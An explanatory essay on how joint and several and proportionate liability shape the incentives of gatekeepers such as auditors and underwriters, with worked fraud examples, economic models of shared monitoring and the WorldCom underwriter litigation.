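# Joint and several versus proportionate liability for gatekeepers who share responsibility

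## Gatekeepers, shared losses and the two liability rules

When several parties contribute to one loss, two main rules govern how much the victim may collect from each of them. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. Proportionate liability limits what each party owes to the share of the loss that a court assigns to it. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Liability of Multiple Defendants* (2014) describes joint and several liability as the more common rule internationally. However, Australia and many US states have moved to proportionate liability for at least some claims, as Congress did for US auditors in 1995.

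The choice between the two rules matters to auditors, underwriters (the investment banks that sell a company's new shares to investors) and other professionals who check a company's statements before investors rely on them. When a company collapses in a fraud, the professionals who missed it may be the only parties left with money. Developers and outside evaluators who review the same AI system before its release could one day face the same problem.

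### What a gatekeeper is

The term "gatekeeper" comes from legal scholarship on corporate fraud. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who could have prevented misconduct but were neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries. One form of this, which he called "gatekeeper liability", falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, a company that wants to sell shares to the public needs an auditor to sign its accounts and an underwriter to bring the shares to market. Either can stop the sale by refusing, without having to investigate like a police force or punish anyone.

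Partnoy complains in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) that scholars do not agree on which gate the gatekeeper keeps, or on who stands on either side of it. For Kraakman, the gate is the certification that the wrongdoing needs to go ahead. In what follows, a gatekeeper is any party whose approval is needed and who could stop another's wrongdoing or error. The primary wrongdoer is the party whose fraud or error the gatekeepers failed to stop. Economists usually call the gatekeeper a "monitor".

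The traditional view is that a gatekeeper will turn away a paying client to protect its own reputation. Suppose a share is worth $50 but buyers do not trust the company's word. If a firm with a good name vouches for the price, buyers will pay it, and the firm has in effect lent the company its reputation. If the firm vouches for $50 when the share is worth $25, it may keep the client and the fee, but it risks losing business once investors find out. Partnoy points out that a profit-seeking gatekeeper will weigh those gains and losses, and that the long-term loss will not necessarily be larger. Coffee's book *Gatekeepers* (2006) starts from a series of corporate disasters, including Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat, that auditors, lawyers, securities analysts and credit-rating agencies failed to stop.

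Legal liability adds a further cost for a gatekeeper who approves a bad deal. This liability supplements that of the primary wrongdoer. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where the two forms of liability together deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and he thinks this is hard to establish.

Most large transactions have several gatekeepers, such as accountants, lawyers and investment bankers. Each has different expertise, and a fraud may be visible only to someone who combines their findings. Tuch observes in *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010) that earlier scholarship mostly ignored this and assumed either a single gatekeeper or several who could each stop a fraud alone. He argues that gatekeepers often depend on one another to deter fraud, and compares their position with that of joint tortfeasors, people whose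 wrongs combine to injure the same victim. In a later article, he warns of gaps, where no gatekeeper checks, and of overlaps, where more than one is responsible. For example, an auditor and an underwriter may both be responsible for the same revenue figure, and each may be tempted to leave it to the other.

### When a gatekeeper is liable, and for how much

A court must decide who is liable before it divides a loss. Under a negligence standard, a gatekeeper is liable only if it took less care than the law requires. Underwriters in the United States, for example, can defend many claims by showing "due diligence", meaning that they investigated the company properly. Under strict liability, a gatekeeper is liable for the harm no matter how much care it took.

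Partnoy proposed a modified form of strict liability for securities gatekeepers. They would lose the due-diligence defence, but could limit their exposure by agreeing in advance to cover a stated percentage of any damages the company pays, say 10%, and disclosing that figure to investors. He argued partly that the existing defence leads firms to spend money building a record that will look good in court, and that the parties then spend more arguing about it.

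The standard of liability and the rule for sharing the loss are separate choices, so either standard can be combined with either rule. They are easy to confuse because complaints about joint and several liability are often complaints about being held liable at all. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Joint and Several Liability Under the Ontario Business Corporations Act* (2011) stresses that a plaintiff must first prove every element of the case against each defendant. Under negligence, an underwriter that took proper care is therefore not liable, and the court divides fault only among the defendants who are.

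The loss must also be a single loss that the court cannot sensibly split. The New Zealand Law Commission gives the example of a leaking house that costs $250,000 to repair. The architect, the builder and the local council each contributed to the damage throughout the building, so each is liable for the full $250,000. A subcontractor who waterproofed one deck badly damaged only that deck and the wall below it, so the subcontractor shares liability for only $75,000.

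Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. Contribution is the right of a party that paid more than its share to recover the excess from the others. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, note that some rules divide the loss equally and others by fault, and that a regime may give no right of contribution at all. Contribution is worth little when the other parties have no money. The part of the loss assigned to a party that cannot pay or cannot be found is the uncollectible share, and most of the debate over the two liability rules is about who should bear it.

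### A $100 million fraud

Suppose a company's manager inflates its profits and the company sells shares using the false accounts. The auditor and the underwriter both check the accounts carelessly and miss the fraud. Investors lose $100 million. A court assigns 70% of the fault to the manager, 20% to the auditor and 10% to the underwriter, the same split the Law Commission of Ontario uses to illustrate the rules with a smaller loss. The manager is bankrupt and pays nothing.

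Under proportionate liability, investors collect $20 million from the auditor and $10 million from the underwriter. They cannot collect the manager's $70 million share, so they bear that loss.

Under joint and several liability, investors can collect all $100 million from the auditor, who can then seek contribution from the underwriter. The amount the auditor recovers depends on the contribution rules. Under the ordinary rule that the New Zealand Law Commission describes, the underwriter owes the auditor only its own 10% share, so the auditor bears $90 million. If the investors had instead collected from the underwriter first, the underwriter would have paid $100 million, recovered $20 million from the auditor and borne $80 million. The underwriter therefore bears either $10 million or $80 million, depending on which defendant the investors pursue first for their own convenience.

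The Commission thought this arbitrary and proposed "supplementary contribution", under which the solvent parties would split the uncollectible share in proportion to their own fault. The auditor is twice as much at fault as the underwriter, so it would take two thirds of the manager's $70 million, or about $47 million, on top of its own $20 million. In total, the auditor would pay about $67 million and the underwriter about $33 million. The New Zealand Government accepted the Commission's main recommendation, to keep joint and several liability, but wanted further work on the others. A court applying ordinary contribution rules would therefore not necessarily reach this split, though relative fault would suggest it.

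The table gives the final burden on each party in millions of dollars, after any contribution.

| Rule | Auditor | Underwriter | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Joint and several, ordinary contribution, investors collect from the auditor | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Joint and several, ordinary contribution, investors collect from the underwriter | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Joint and several, uncollectible share split by relative fault | 67 | 33 | 0 |

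If the manager could pay, every row would be the same. The manager would pay $70 million, the auditor $20 million and the underwriter $10 million, and investors would bear no loss.

The zeros in the last column slightly overstate how well joint and several liability protects investors, because they assume that investors have already won against both gatekeepers. If investors win against the bankrupt manager but fail to prove their case against the auditor or the underwriter, they collect nothing under either rule. Investors may also settle early for less than the full amount. Considering both possibilities, Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that under joint and several liability the victim and the solvent defendant generally share the shortfall, contrary to the common belief that it falls on the solvent defendant alone.

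### The argument about fairness

Gatekeepers say that a slightly careless party should not have to pay for someone else's fraud. Ontario's accountants told the Law Commission of Ontario that auditors should answer for what they did or failed to do, but should not become guarantors of every company they audit. They also complained that plaintiffs can choose to sue the party with "deep pockets", since an insured professional firm is a more attractive target than a bankrupt executive.

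Pressler and Schieffer (1988), in *Joint and Several Liability*, note that in theory a party found 1% at fault can owe the entire award. The authors, a US senator and his chief of staff, collected cases from outside finance. In one, a driver high on drugs ran a stop sign in Los Angeles and hit another car. The jury found that the city had helped cause the crash by failing to trim the hedges near the intersection. The verdict was $2.16 million. The driver had no money, three other defendants settled for a total of $200,000, and the city had to pay the rest.

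The imbalance can also arise even when every defendant is solvent. Kornhauser and Revesz consider two solvent defendants who are 25% and 75% at fault for a loss of $100. The plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning against each, and the two outcomes are independent. Under joint and several liability, the less blameworthy defendant pays $25 if both lose and the full $100 if it alone loses, each with a probability of one in four. Its expected liability is $31.25, more than 70% of the other defendant's $43.75, although it has only a third of the other's fault. Under proportionate liability, the expected amounts would be $12.50 and $37.50, in proportion to fault.

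The argument for joint and several liability is that the investors in the example did nothing wrong, and it seems unfair to make them bear a bankrupt's share while two firms that helped to cause the loss can afford to pay it. The New Zealand Law Commission found this argument decisive. On the Commission's reasoning, each gatekeeper's carelessness was a but-for cause of the loss, meaning that the loss would not have happened without it. If the auditor had done its job, the sale would have stopped and investors would have kept all $100 million. The auditor's 20% share measures its blame relative to the others, and does not mean that it caused only $20 million of the loss. For the same reason, the Commission rejected the common description of the dispute as one between an innocent plaintiff and an innocent defendant. A defendant found liable for the whole loss is not innocent, although the Commission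 accepted that the result can be harsh when the defendant's fault is very small.

Victims also have a practical argument for joint and several liability. Under proportionate liability, investors have to find and sue everyone who may have contributed to the loss, and a defendant gains by blaming people who are not in court. If a court accepts that a defunct law firm was 15% at fault, investors may be unable to recover that 15% of their loss. David Debenham, a legal and accounting commentator whom the Law Commission of Ontario quotes, argues that an auditor is much better placed than an investor to know who produced the false figures. Joint and several liability gives the auditor a reason to bring those people into the case.

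Both commissions sided with the victim. But such fairness arguments rarely change minds, and the New Zealand Law Commission observed that people's views tend to depend on whether they expect to be plaintiffs or defendants. The commission was willing in principle to shift the risk to victims if proportionate liability made the economy work better, but found no empirical evidence that it did.

All of this concerns a loss that has already happened, but the auditor and the underwriter decide how carefully to check the accounts before anyone knows whether they contain a fraud. The auditor's decision may depend on whether it would owe $20 million, $67 million or $90 million for missing one. Under either rule, the auditor also knows that the underwriter is supposed to be checking, which may affect how much it does itself. Which rule makes them both check more carefully?

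## How shared damages change each monitor's effort

If every liable party can pay what it owes, the two rules give a gatekeeper the same incentive to check. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, point out that once contribution claims under joint and several liability are settled, each party has paid its own share, just as it would under proportionate liability. An auditor deciding how hard to check cares about what it will finally pay, so any temptation to leave the work to the underwriter because the loss is shared exists under either rule.

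This assumes that the victim wins against all the defendants or none. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, notes that joint and several liability generally makes a claim worth more, which affects how much care defendants take. In the earlier example of two solvent defendants, it raised their combined expected payment from $50 to $75, because the plaintiff could lose to one and still collect everything from the other. The models below leave out this effect and treat the outcome in court as certain.

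### Two monitors looking for the same error

Dillbary (2013), in *Tortfest*, gives an example of how sharing a loss can discourage care. A gas supplier could prevent a $100 injury to a restaurant customer by installing a $60 detector, and the restaurant owner could prevent the same injury with a $70 fire extinguisher. If neither does anything and a court splits the damages equally, each pays $50. Neither will spend $60 or $70 to avoid paying $50, so the injury happens even though the $60 detector would have prevented it.

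When parties share damages, each has less incentive to prevent the harm. Economists call this "dilution of liability". Steven Shavell and others identified the problem in the 1980s. It gets worse as the number of parties grows. If fifty bystanders could each prevent a $100 loss and would share the damages equally, none of them would spend more than $2 to prevent it.

In these examples a single precaution prevents the harm completely. Audits and other reviews are less reliable, and Guttel and Leshem's model allows for this. Their example involves two manufacturers who each make one component of a product, but the figures apply equally well to two monitors who check the same accounts for the same error. A careless monitor misses the error with probability ⅔ and a careful one with probability ⅓. If both miss it, investors lose 90 (say, $90 million). The two checks are substitutes because harm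 occurs only if both fail.

When both monitors are careless, they both miss the error with probability ⅔ × ⅔, or 4/9, so the expected harm is 40. If one is careful, the expected harm falls to 20, and if both are careful, it falls to 10. The first careful check therefore saves 20 and the second saves another 10. Both checks are worth paying for if each costs less than 10, but only one is if each costs between 10 and 20.

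Suppose the monitors are strictly liable, so they must compensate investors however careful they were. The court divides the damages according to how likely each monitor was to miss the error. Two equally careful monitors pay half each. If only one was careful, it pays a third and the other pays two thirds. The table shows what one monitor can expect to pay in total, where *c* is the cost of checking carefully.

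| | The other monitor is careful | The other monitor is careless |
|---|---|---|
| This monitor is careful | 5 + *c* | 6⅔ + *c* |
| This monitor is careless | 13⅓ | 20 |

If a careful check costs 16 and would reduce the expected harm from 40 to 20, one of the monitors should do it. But a monitor whose colleague is careless would reduce its own expected damages only from 20 to 6⅔ by checking, a saving of 13⅓. If its colleague is careful, it would save 8⅓. Both savings are less than the 16 the check costs, so neither monitor checks carefully, whatever it expects the other to do. Together they bear an expected loss of 40, when a single careful check would have reduced their total costs to 36.

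Part of the benefit of each check goes to the other monitor. When one monitor starts checking, the expected harm falls by 20 but its own damages fall by only 13⅓. Its careless colleague saves the other 6⅔. Dividing the damages equally would make the problem worse, because a monitor would save only 10 by checking alone and only 5 if its colleague was already checking. Dividing them by relative carelessness gives a monitor an extra reason to check, because a careful monitor pays a smaller share, but the extra incentive is too weak.

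The next table compares the efficient outcome with what the monitors do when the court divides damages by relative carelessness.

| Cost of a careful check | Who should check carefully | Who does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8⅓ | Both | Both |
| 8⅓ to 10 | Both | One, if they can coordinate |
| 10 to 13⅓ | One | One, if they can coordinate |
| 13⅓ to 20 | One | Neither |
| Above 20 | Neither | Neither |

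Coordination is difficult because each monitor would prefer the other to do the checking. If they cannot agree, Guttel and Leshem expect them to choose at random. By these figures, at a cost of 12, each would check carefully about 27% of the time, so more than half the time neither would.

Having the monitors act in sequence can solve this part of the problem, provided the second can see what the first did. The first will be careless because it knows the second will then find it worthwhile to check. Only one monitor checks carefully, which is the right amount when the cost is between 10 and 13⅓. The monitors still do too little when the cost is between 8⅓ and 10 or between 13⅓ and 20.

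Guttel and Leshem also assume that the two parties cannot sign a contract requiring the right amount of care, or that doing so would cost too much. This assumption is less convincing for an auditor and an underwriter working on the same share sale than for two strangers. The auditor and underwriter would both gain from agreeing to share the cost of a check, but each would need a way to confirm that the other had done the work.

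### Making one party responsible

One response to free-riding is to stop dividing the loss. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, distinguished between "joint care" cases, where it is efficient for both parties to take care, and "alternative care" cases, where only one of them should. Which case applies depends on the cost of a check as well as its type. The two monitors' checks are always substitutes, but the case is one of joint care when a check costs less than 10 and alternative care when it costs between 10 and 20.

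Landes and Posner used the distinction to explain indemnity, a legal doctrine that shifts the whole loss from one liable party to another who was better placed to prevent it. Dillbary gives the example of a general contractor who could prevent a $100 loss for $60 and a subcontractor who could prevent it for $55. If they split the damages equally, each would owe $50, which is less than either would spend on prevention, so neither acts. With indemnity, the subcontractor would owe the full $100, so it spends $55 to prevent the loss.

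Indemnity requires a court to work out who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. Alon Harel and Assaf Jacob, whose work Dillbary discusses, argue that even an arbitrary choice can solve the problem. If everyone knows that the tallest bystander will have to pay, that person will act. A legislature could similarly make the auditor alone responsible for a company's accounts. The underwriter would then have no liability-based reason to check them, which is a disadvantage if a second check would be worth its cost.

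Guttel and Leshem would keep both monitors liable but change the split. When one monitor is careful and the other careless, the expected harm is 20, of which the careless monitor pays 13⅓. If the careless monitor paid 15 and the careful one 5, both would check whenever checking cost less than 10. For costs between 15 and 20, the careless monitor would have to pay the full 20 to ensure that one of them had a reason to check.

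### Two monitors guarding against different errors

The result reverses when the checks are complementary. Suppose the auditor checks a company's revenue and the underwriter checks whether the company owns its main patent. Both the revenue figure and the patent claim are false, and investors will lose 90 if either error gets through. Each monitor again misses the error in its area with probability ⅔ if careless and ⅓ if careful.

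Investors are now safe only if both checks succeed. When both monitors are careless, this happens with probability ⅓ × ⅓, or 1/9, so the expected harm is 80. It falls to 70 if one monitor is careful and to 50 if both are. The first careful check saves only 10, because the other error will probably get through anyway. The second saves 20. Together they save 30, so both monitors should be careful if each careful check costs less than 15, and neither should if it costs more.

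The same division of damages produces these expected payments under strict liability:

| | The other monitor is careful | The other monitor is careless |
|---|---|---|
| This monitor is careful | 25 + *c* | 23⅓ + *c* |
| This monitor is careless | 46⅔ | 40 |

If checking costs 16, neither monitor should check. But checking cuts a monitor's damages by 16⅔, from 40 to 23⅓, if the other monitor is careless, and by 21⅔ if the other is careful. Both therefore check, and each ends up with costs of 41 instead of the 40 it would have had if neither had checked. Each checks partly to push a larger share of the damages onto the other. When one monitor becomes careful and the other stays careless, the expected harm falls by 10, but the careless monitor's damages rise from 40 to 46⅔.

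When care costs between 16⅔ and 21⅔, each monitor prefers to do whatever the other does. Guttel and Leshem compare this to an arms race in which each side would stay unarmed if it were sure the other would too. The waste can be larger in this range. If care costs 20, both monitors could be stuck taking care at a total cost of 90, when carelessness by both would have cost them 80.

These figures assume that both monitors are liable even if only one of them missed its error. In practice, an underwriter who correctly investigated the patent might owe nothing for the auditor's mistake about revenue. Guttel and Leshem show that the incentive to check too much is stronger when a monitor pays only if its own check fails. Each monitor will then check carefully at any cost up to 23⅓, whatever the other does. Guttel, Procaccia and Winter (2021), in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, also prove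 that under strict liability, excessive care can be the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no party could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

The correction for complementary checks is to charge the careless monitor slightly less. With one careful and one careless monitor, the expected harm is 70, and Guttel and Leshem would have the careless monitor pay 45 instead of its proportional share of 46⅔. Leshem shows in *Allocation of Liability* that courts could make such corrections by combining an equal split with a proportional one. Here, weighting the equal split by one seventh and the proportional split by six sevenths makes the careless monitor pay 45 and the careful one 25. The more easily one party's precautions can substitute for the other's, the more weight the proportional split should have.

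Such corrections are hard to defend as fair, because an auditor who was equally careless in two cases would owe a different share in each, depending on what the underwriter was checking. The corrections also require a court to know how the checks interact and roughly what they cost. A court with that much information could instead apply a negligence rule, deciding how carefully each monitor should have checked and holding liable only those who did less.

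### What changes under negligence

Under a negligence rule, a monitor that takes the required care pays nothing, even if it misses the error. This gives it a much stronger reason to check. Kornhauser and Revesz argue that under this rule, if liability is joint and several, defendants are solvent, and the court sets the standard of care at the efficient level, the only equilibrium is for everyone to take the required care.

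Kornhauser and Revesz model two firms dumping waste in the same landfill, but the argument is easier to follow with the two monitors looking for the same error. Suppose a careful check costs 9. Both monitors should check, although under strict liability one of them would not. Kornhauser and Revesz simplify by making careless parties liable only for the harm that due care would have prevented. Expected harm is 10 if both monitors are careful and 20 if only one is. The careless monitor would owe the extra 10, so it would rather spend 9 on checking.

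It is not an equilibrium for both monitors to be careless either. The expected harm would be 40 instead of 10, so together they would owe 30. However the court divided the 30, at least one monitor would owe 15 or more and could avoid paying it by spending 9 on care.

Kornhauser and Revesz, by contrast, find that a firm may profit from dumping too much waste under proportionate liability. In their landfill model, each firm's share of the damages depends on how much it dumped. A firm that dumped no more than the permitted amount is not negligent and pays nothing, even though its waste contributed to the damage. The court deducts that contribution from what the negligent firm owes, and the victim cannot recover it from anyone. The negligent firm therefore pays for only part of the extra damage it caused.

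Under this rule, if only one of the two monitors were careless, it would pay two thirds of the extra 10, or 6⅔. That is less than the 9 a careful check would cost it, so it would stop checking. Investors would bear the other 3⅓.

Guttel and Leshem, by contrast, say that the division of damages does not affect care under negligence. In their example, two parties can each spend 20 to help prevent a harm of 100. If both are negligent, A pays 90% of the damages and B pays 10%. A will take care, since spending 20 is better than paying 90. B also takes care, even though 10 is less than 20, because once A is careful, B would be the only negligent party and would owe the full 100.

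When only one party is careless, Kornhauser and Revesz deduct the careful party's causal share from the careless party's liability under proportionate liability, while Guttel and Leshem deduct nothing. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, makes the same assumption as Guttel and Leshem for comparative negligence, which divides losses between a negligent injurer and a negligent victim. If only one of them is negligent, that party bears the entire loss. The split between two negligent parties then makes no difference, because in equilibrium both take due care.

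For auditors and underwriters, Guttel and Leshem's assumption seems more realistic. A court can measure how much waste a careful firm put into a landfill, but it would find it harder to determine what share of a fraud a careful underwriter caused by failing to detect it. Courts that divide losses by fault would normally assign the careful underwriter no share, as the Law Commission of Ontario's description implies.

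Even with a deduction, the effect depends on how the court measures the loss. If the lone careless monitor had to pay two thirds of the full expected harm of 20, it would owe 13⅓, so it would still check at a cost of 9. Kornhauser and Revesz report that counting the full loss makes essentially no difference to their landfill results, but it changes the outcome in this example.

Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, proves the more general result, which he credits to Landes and Posner. Let *x* and *y* be what the two parties spend on care, and let *H* be the expected harm at those levels. The efficient amounts are *x*\* and *y*\*, which leave an expected harm of *H*\*. Suppose both parties are negligent, with the first paying a share *s* of the damages and the second paying the rest. Either of them could escape liability by spending the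 efficient amount. If they both prefer to remain negligent, then:

*x* + *sH* ≤ *x*\*

*y* + (1 − *s*)*H* ≤ *y*\*

Adding the two lines gives *x* + *y* + *H* ≤ *x*\* + *y*\*. The efficient amounts by definition minimize the total cost of care and harm, so *x* + *y* + *H* must be at least *x*\* + *y*\* + *H*\*. Both statements cannot be true if any risk of harm remains at those amounts. At least one party must therefore prefer to take due care, and the other then faces the whole loss and does the same.

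Adding the lines cancels the share *s*, so the result holds for any division. It holds even without a right of contribution, where each party's expected share is the probability that the victim sues it instead of the other party.

### When the negligence result fails

The proof assumes that courts know what each party did and what it should have done. Landes and Posner thought that adding some uncertainty to the model would not change their conclusion. Golding finds that this is true only if the parties are as uncertain as the court. In that case, a court can usually adjust the standard of care to produce efficient behaviour under any sharing rule. If the parties know more than the court, the court will find some of them negligent in equilibrium, and the way it divides damages will affect how much care they take. Allowing contribution can then produce better results than forbidding it, because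 the court can adjust the shares as well as the standard.

This is a serious qualification for gatekeepers because an auditor knows much more than a judge about how thoroughly its staff tested a set of accounts and which warning signs they decided to ignore.

The standard must also be right for the group as a whole. Dillbary imagines campers who must each spend $40 to avoid starting a fire that would destroy a $90 cabin. A court looking at one camper would call it negligent not to spend the $40. With two campers, the precautions cost $80 and are still worthwhile, but with three they cost $120, which is more than the cabin is worth. If all three are careless, each owes $30 and has no reason to spend $40, so dilution of liability prevents a waste of money. This depends on each camper expecting the others to be careless, because a camper who expected the other two to take care would face the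 full $90 alone and would take care as well. Similarly, a court that asks whether each of several gatekeepers should have done one more test may demand more testing than the loss justifies.

Fraud creates another difficulty, because the manager is at fault whatever the gatekeepers do. Suppose that in the $100 million fraud the underwriter was careful and the manager can pay. If the remaining fault is still divided 70 to 20 between the manager and the auditor, the auditor bears about $22 million after contribution rather than the whole loss, even though it was the only careless gatekeeper. The proof deals with this by assuming that the manager also responds to liability and so does not commit the fraud. But a manager who expects to escape detection, or who has no money to lose, may commit it anyway.

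### When liabilities do not add up to the loss

Lando and Schweizer (2021) show in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* that a negligence rule produces efficient care in every equilibrium if the negligent parties' payments always add up to at least the harm that their negligence added. They call this condition the "compensation principle", and it applies to any number of parties. The reasoning is the same as in Golding's proof. Two negligent parties who must together pay for all the extra harm cannot both gain from causing it, unless the harm is smaller than the cost of preventing it.

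A careful party must also owe nothing. Strict liability compensates victims in full too, but the two monitors still free-ride because a careful monitor has to pay part of the damages. The proportionate rule in Kornhauser and Revesz's model protects the careful party but leaves the victim with an uncompensated loss.

Victims can also be undercompensated if each negligent party owes only for the part of the loss it was the but-for cause of. Lando and Schweizer give the example of two firms that can pollute a river. If only one firm pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth 1, and avoiding pollution costs each firm 49. Both firms should avoid polluting, since this would cost 98 in total and save fish worth 100.

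But if both firms pollute the river, each can correctly say that 70 fish would have died without its pollution. Each is the but-for cause of only 30 deaths, so the firms pay 60 in total for killing 100 fish. Neither firm will spend 49 to avoid paying 30 in damages.

The same thing can happen with complementary checks, such as the auditor's check of revenue and the underwriter's check of the patent. Suppose a careful check costs 12. Both monitors should check, because spending 24 in total would reduce the expected harm by 30, from 80 to 50. But if both are careless, one careful check would reduce the expected harm only to 70. Each monitor therefore has an expected but-for liability of 10 and will not spend 12 to avoid it. Investors recover an expected 20, although the monitors' carelessness has added 30 to the expected harm.

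The missing 10 comes from cases in which both errors get through. The auditor can then argue in its defence that the false patent claim would have ruined investors anyway, and the underwriter can say the same about the false revenue figure.

Care by both monitors is also an equilibrium. If the underwriter is careful, an auditor who becomes careless raises the expected harm from 50 to 70 and would owe the extra 20, so it prefers to spend 12 on care. Shavell had shown in 1980 that due care by everyone is always an equilibrium under but-for causation, and many economists concluded that the but-for requirement did not weaken incentives. Lando and Schweizer accept his result but show that a second, inefficient equilibrium can also exist. Two monitors who expect each other to be careless may never reach the better one.

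Substitute checks do not have this problem. Suppose both monitors look for the same error. If both are careless, either could have reduced the expected harm from 40 to 20 by being careful. Each is therefore the but-for cause of an expected loss of 20, and the total of 40 exceeds the 30 that their carelessness added. In general, but-for causation works if one party's carelessness does more harm when the other is careless too. It can fail if one party's carelessness is enough to do most of the damage.

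American courts have not handled such cases consistently. In one that Lando and Schweizer discuss, a man died from two bullet wounds, either of which would have killed him. A properly made bulletproof vest would have stopped only one of the bullets, but his family still won on appeal against the manufacturer. In another, a company leased out a car with defective brakes and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake, and the court held that the company had not caused the injury. The brakes and the driver were complementary safeguards, and the driver's failure to brake protected the company from liability for the defective brakes.

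Lando and Schweizer recommend holding a negligent party liable if its negligence was either necessary or sufficient for the harm, at least when the other sufficient cause was also negligence. In the example, this would make the auditor and the underwriter jointly responsible for the full 30 if both were careless. At least one would owe 15 or more, so it would prefer to spend 12 on checking. The other would then owe 20 if it alone were careless, so it would check too.

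With three or more parties, even this may not be enough. If three people push a car over a cliff and moving it takes only two, no one person's push was necessary or sufficient. The test in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, is whether a party's negligence was a necessary part of some group of negligent acts that was sufficient to cause the harm. Lando and Schweizer show that this test restores efficient incentives when the parties act at the same time. They show the same for the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds to the harm over every order in which the parties could be counted.

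Courts often cannot tell how much harm would have occurred if one party had been careful, so they may hold all the negligent parties jointly liable for everything their combined negligence caused. Lando and Schweizer find that this also gives the parties the right incentive to take care, since victims recover the full amount. But someone who contributed very little may owe too much, and may respond by giving up a useful activity. An auditor, for example, might refuse risky clients.

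## When one gatekeeper may rely on another's check

A liability rule discourages a gatekeeper from relying on someone else's check only if the law treats that reliance as a fault. The negligence results in the previous section were based on the assumption that each monitor had a duty to check for itself. But if a court decides that a reasonable underwriter would have trusted the auditor's figures, an underwriter that trusted them was not negligent and owes nothing, whichever rule the court uses to share the loss.

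Suppose the law allowed the underwriter in the $100 million fraud to rely on the auditor. Under proportionate liability, if the remaining parties split the fault in the same ratio as before, investors would collect about $22 million instead of $30 million. Under joint and several liability, the auditor would owe the full $100 million and could not seek contribution from the underwriter. Under either rule, the auditor would have more reason to check the accounts, and liability would give the underwriter no reason to check them.

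Strict liability would make it unnecessary to decide when one gatekeeper may rely on another's check, because reasonable reliance would be no defence. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) discusses John Coffee's proposal to turn gatekeepers other than lawyers into insurers. Coffee would cap each gatekeeper's liability at a multiple of the highest annual revenue it recently received from the client. Current US law on public offerings instead lets gatekeepers defend themselves by showing that they took care, so it has to specify when reliance counts as care.

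### Section 11 and its two standards

A company that sells securities to the public in the United States files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if that statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact. They can sue the company, its directors, anyone who signed the statement, the underwriters and the accountants who certified part of it. They do not have to prove intent to deceive.

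The company cannot escape liability by proving that it took care, but the other defendants can. Lawyers call this defence due diligence, though the phrase does not appear in the Act. The federal judge Cote (2004) explained in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* that what an underwriter must prove depends on whether an expert vouched for the false statement.

If a statement does not rest on an expert's authority, the underwriter must show, to avoid liability, that it made a reasonable investigation and then had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. If the statement does rest on an expert's authority, the underwriter does not have to investigate and must show only that it did not believe the statement was false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. In both cases, the test of reasonableness is what a prudent person would do when managing their own property.

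Audited annual accounts are the main example of statements that rest on an expert's authority. Quarterly accounts do not qualify. An auditor usually reviews them and sends the underwriters a "comfort letter" reporting that it noticed nothing wrong, but this review involves much less testing than an audit. In 1979 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, assured auditors that they would not be liable under Section 11 for these reviews and said that underwriters could not treat the reviews as expert opinions. An underwriter may therefore rely on an auditor's work without doing its own investigation only if investors can sue the auditor over that work.

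This arrangement would leave a gap if auditors could escape liability for accounts they had certified. *Court Denies Audit Firm's Motion for Interlocutory Appeal and Reconsideration* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes an attempt by the accounting firm PwC, which asked a federal judge in New York to dismiss Section 11 claims over the registration statement of Clarivate, an information company. The judge held in March 2026 that PwC could be liable for misstatements in what it had certified, and in May refused to reconsider.

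The standard for a reasonable investigation comes from *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968). The underwriters had read the company's documents and questioned its managers, but had made almost no attempt to verify the answers. The judge held that this was not enough, because if underwriters could take the managers' word for everything, making underwriters liable would give investors no extra protection.

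### The WorldCom underwriters

WorldCom, a US telephone company, sold about $5 billion of bonds in May 2000 and another $11.9 billion in May 2001. The 2001 sale was the largest public debt offering in American history at the time. WorldCom's biggest expense was "line costs", mainly what it paid to carry calls and data over telephone networks. In early 2001 its managers began recording some of these running costs as long-term investments, which made the company look more profitable. They recorded $771 million this way in the first quarter. The company announced the misreporting in June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy the following month.

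Bondholders sued the banks that had underwritten the two sales. The banks argued that WorldCom's managers had deceived everyone, including Arthur Andersen, the company's auditor for almost twenty years. The banks said they had been entitled to rely on Andersen's audits of the annual accounts and on its comfort letters for the quarterly ones.

Most of the banks said they had also relied on the investigation by the two banks that led the offerings, J.P. Morgan and Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney. For the 2001 sale, a memorandum by the underwriters' lawyers records telephone calls with WorldCom on two days, one of which included Andersen. The team also read board minutes, public filings, press releases and a credit agreement. The smaller banks therefore relied on the lead banks, which relied on Andersen and the answers WorldCom's finance chief gave on the calls.

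Cote held that underwriters may not rely blindly even on audited accounts. If they find a "red flag", information that would shake a prudent person's confidence in the figures, they must look further. The bondholders proposed three such red flags.

The strongest alleged red flag was WorldCom's ratio of line costs to revenue, which was well below those of its closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. The banks replied that anyone could have made the comparison from public information and that nobody else had announced a suspicion of fraud. Cote rejected this argument because underwriters are supposed to apply their own expertise to public information. She ruled that a jury could treat the ratio as a red flag for both offerings.

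For the 2001 offering, a jury could also consider how WorldCom had valued its assets. Its long-distance business was deteriorating, and AT&T and Sprint had written down the value of their core networks in 2000, but WorldCom had not.

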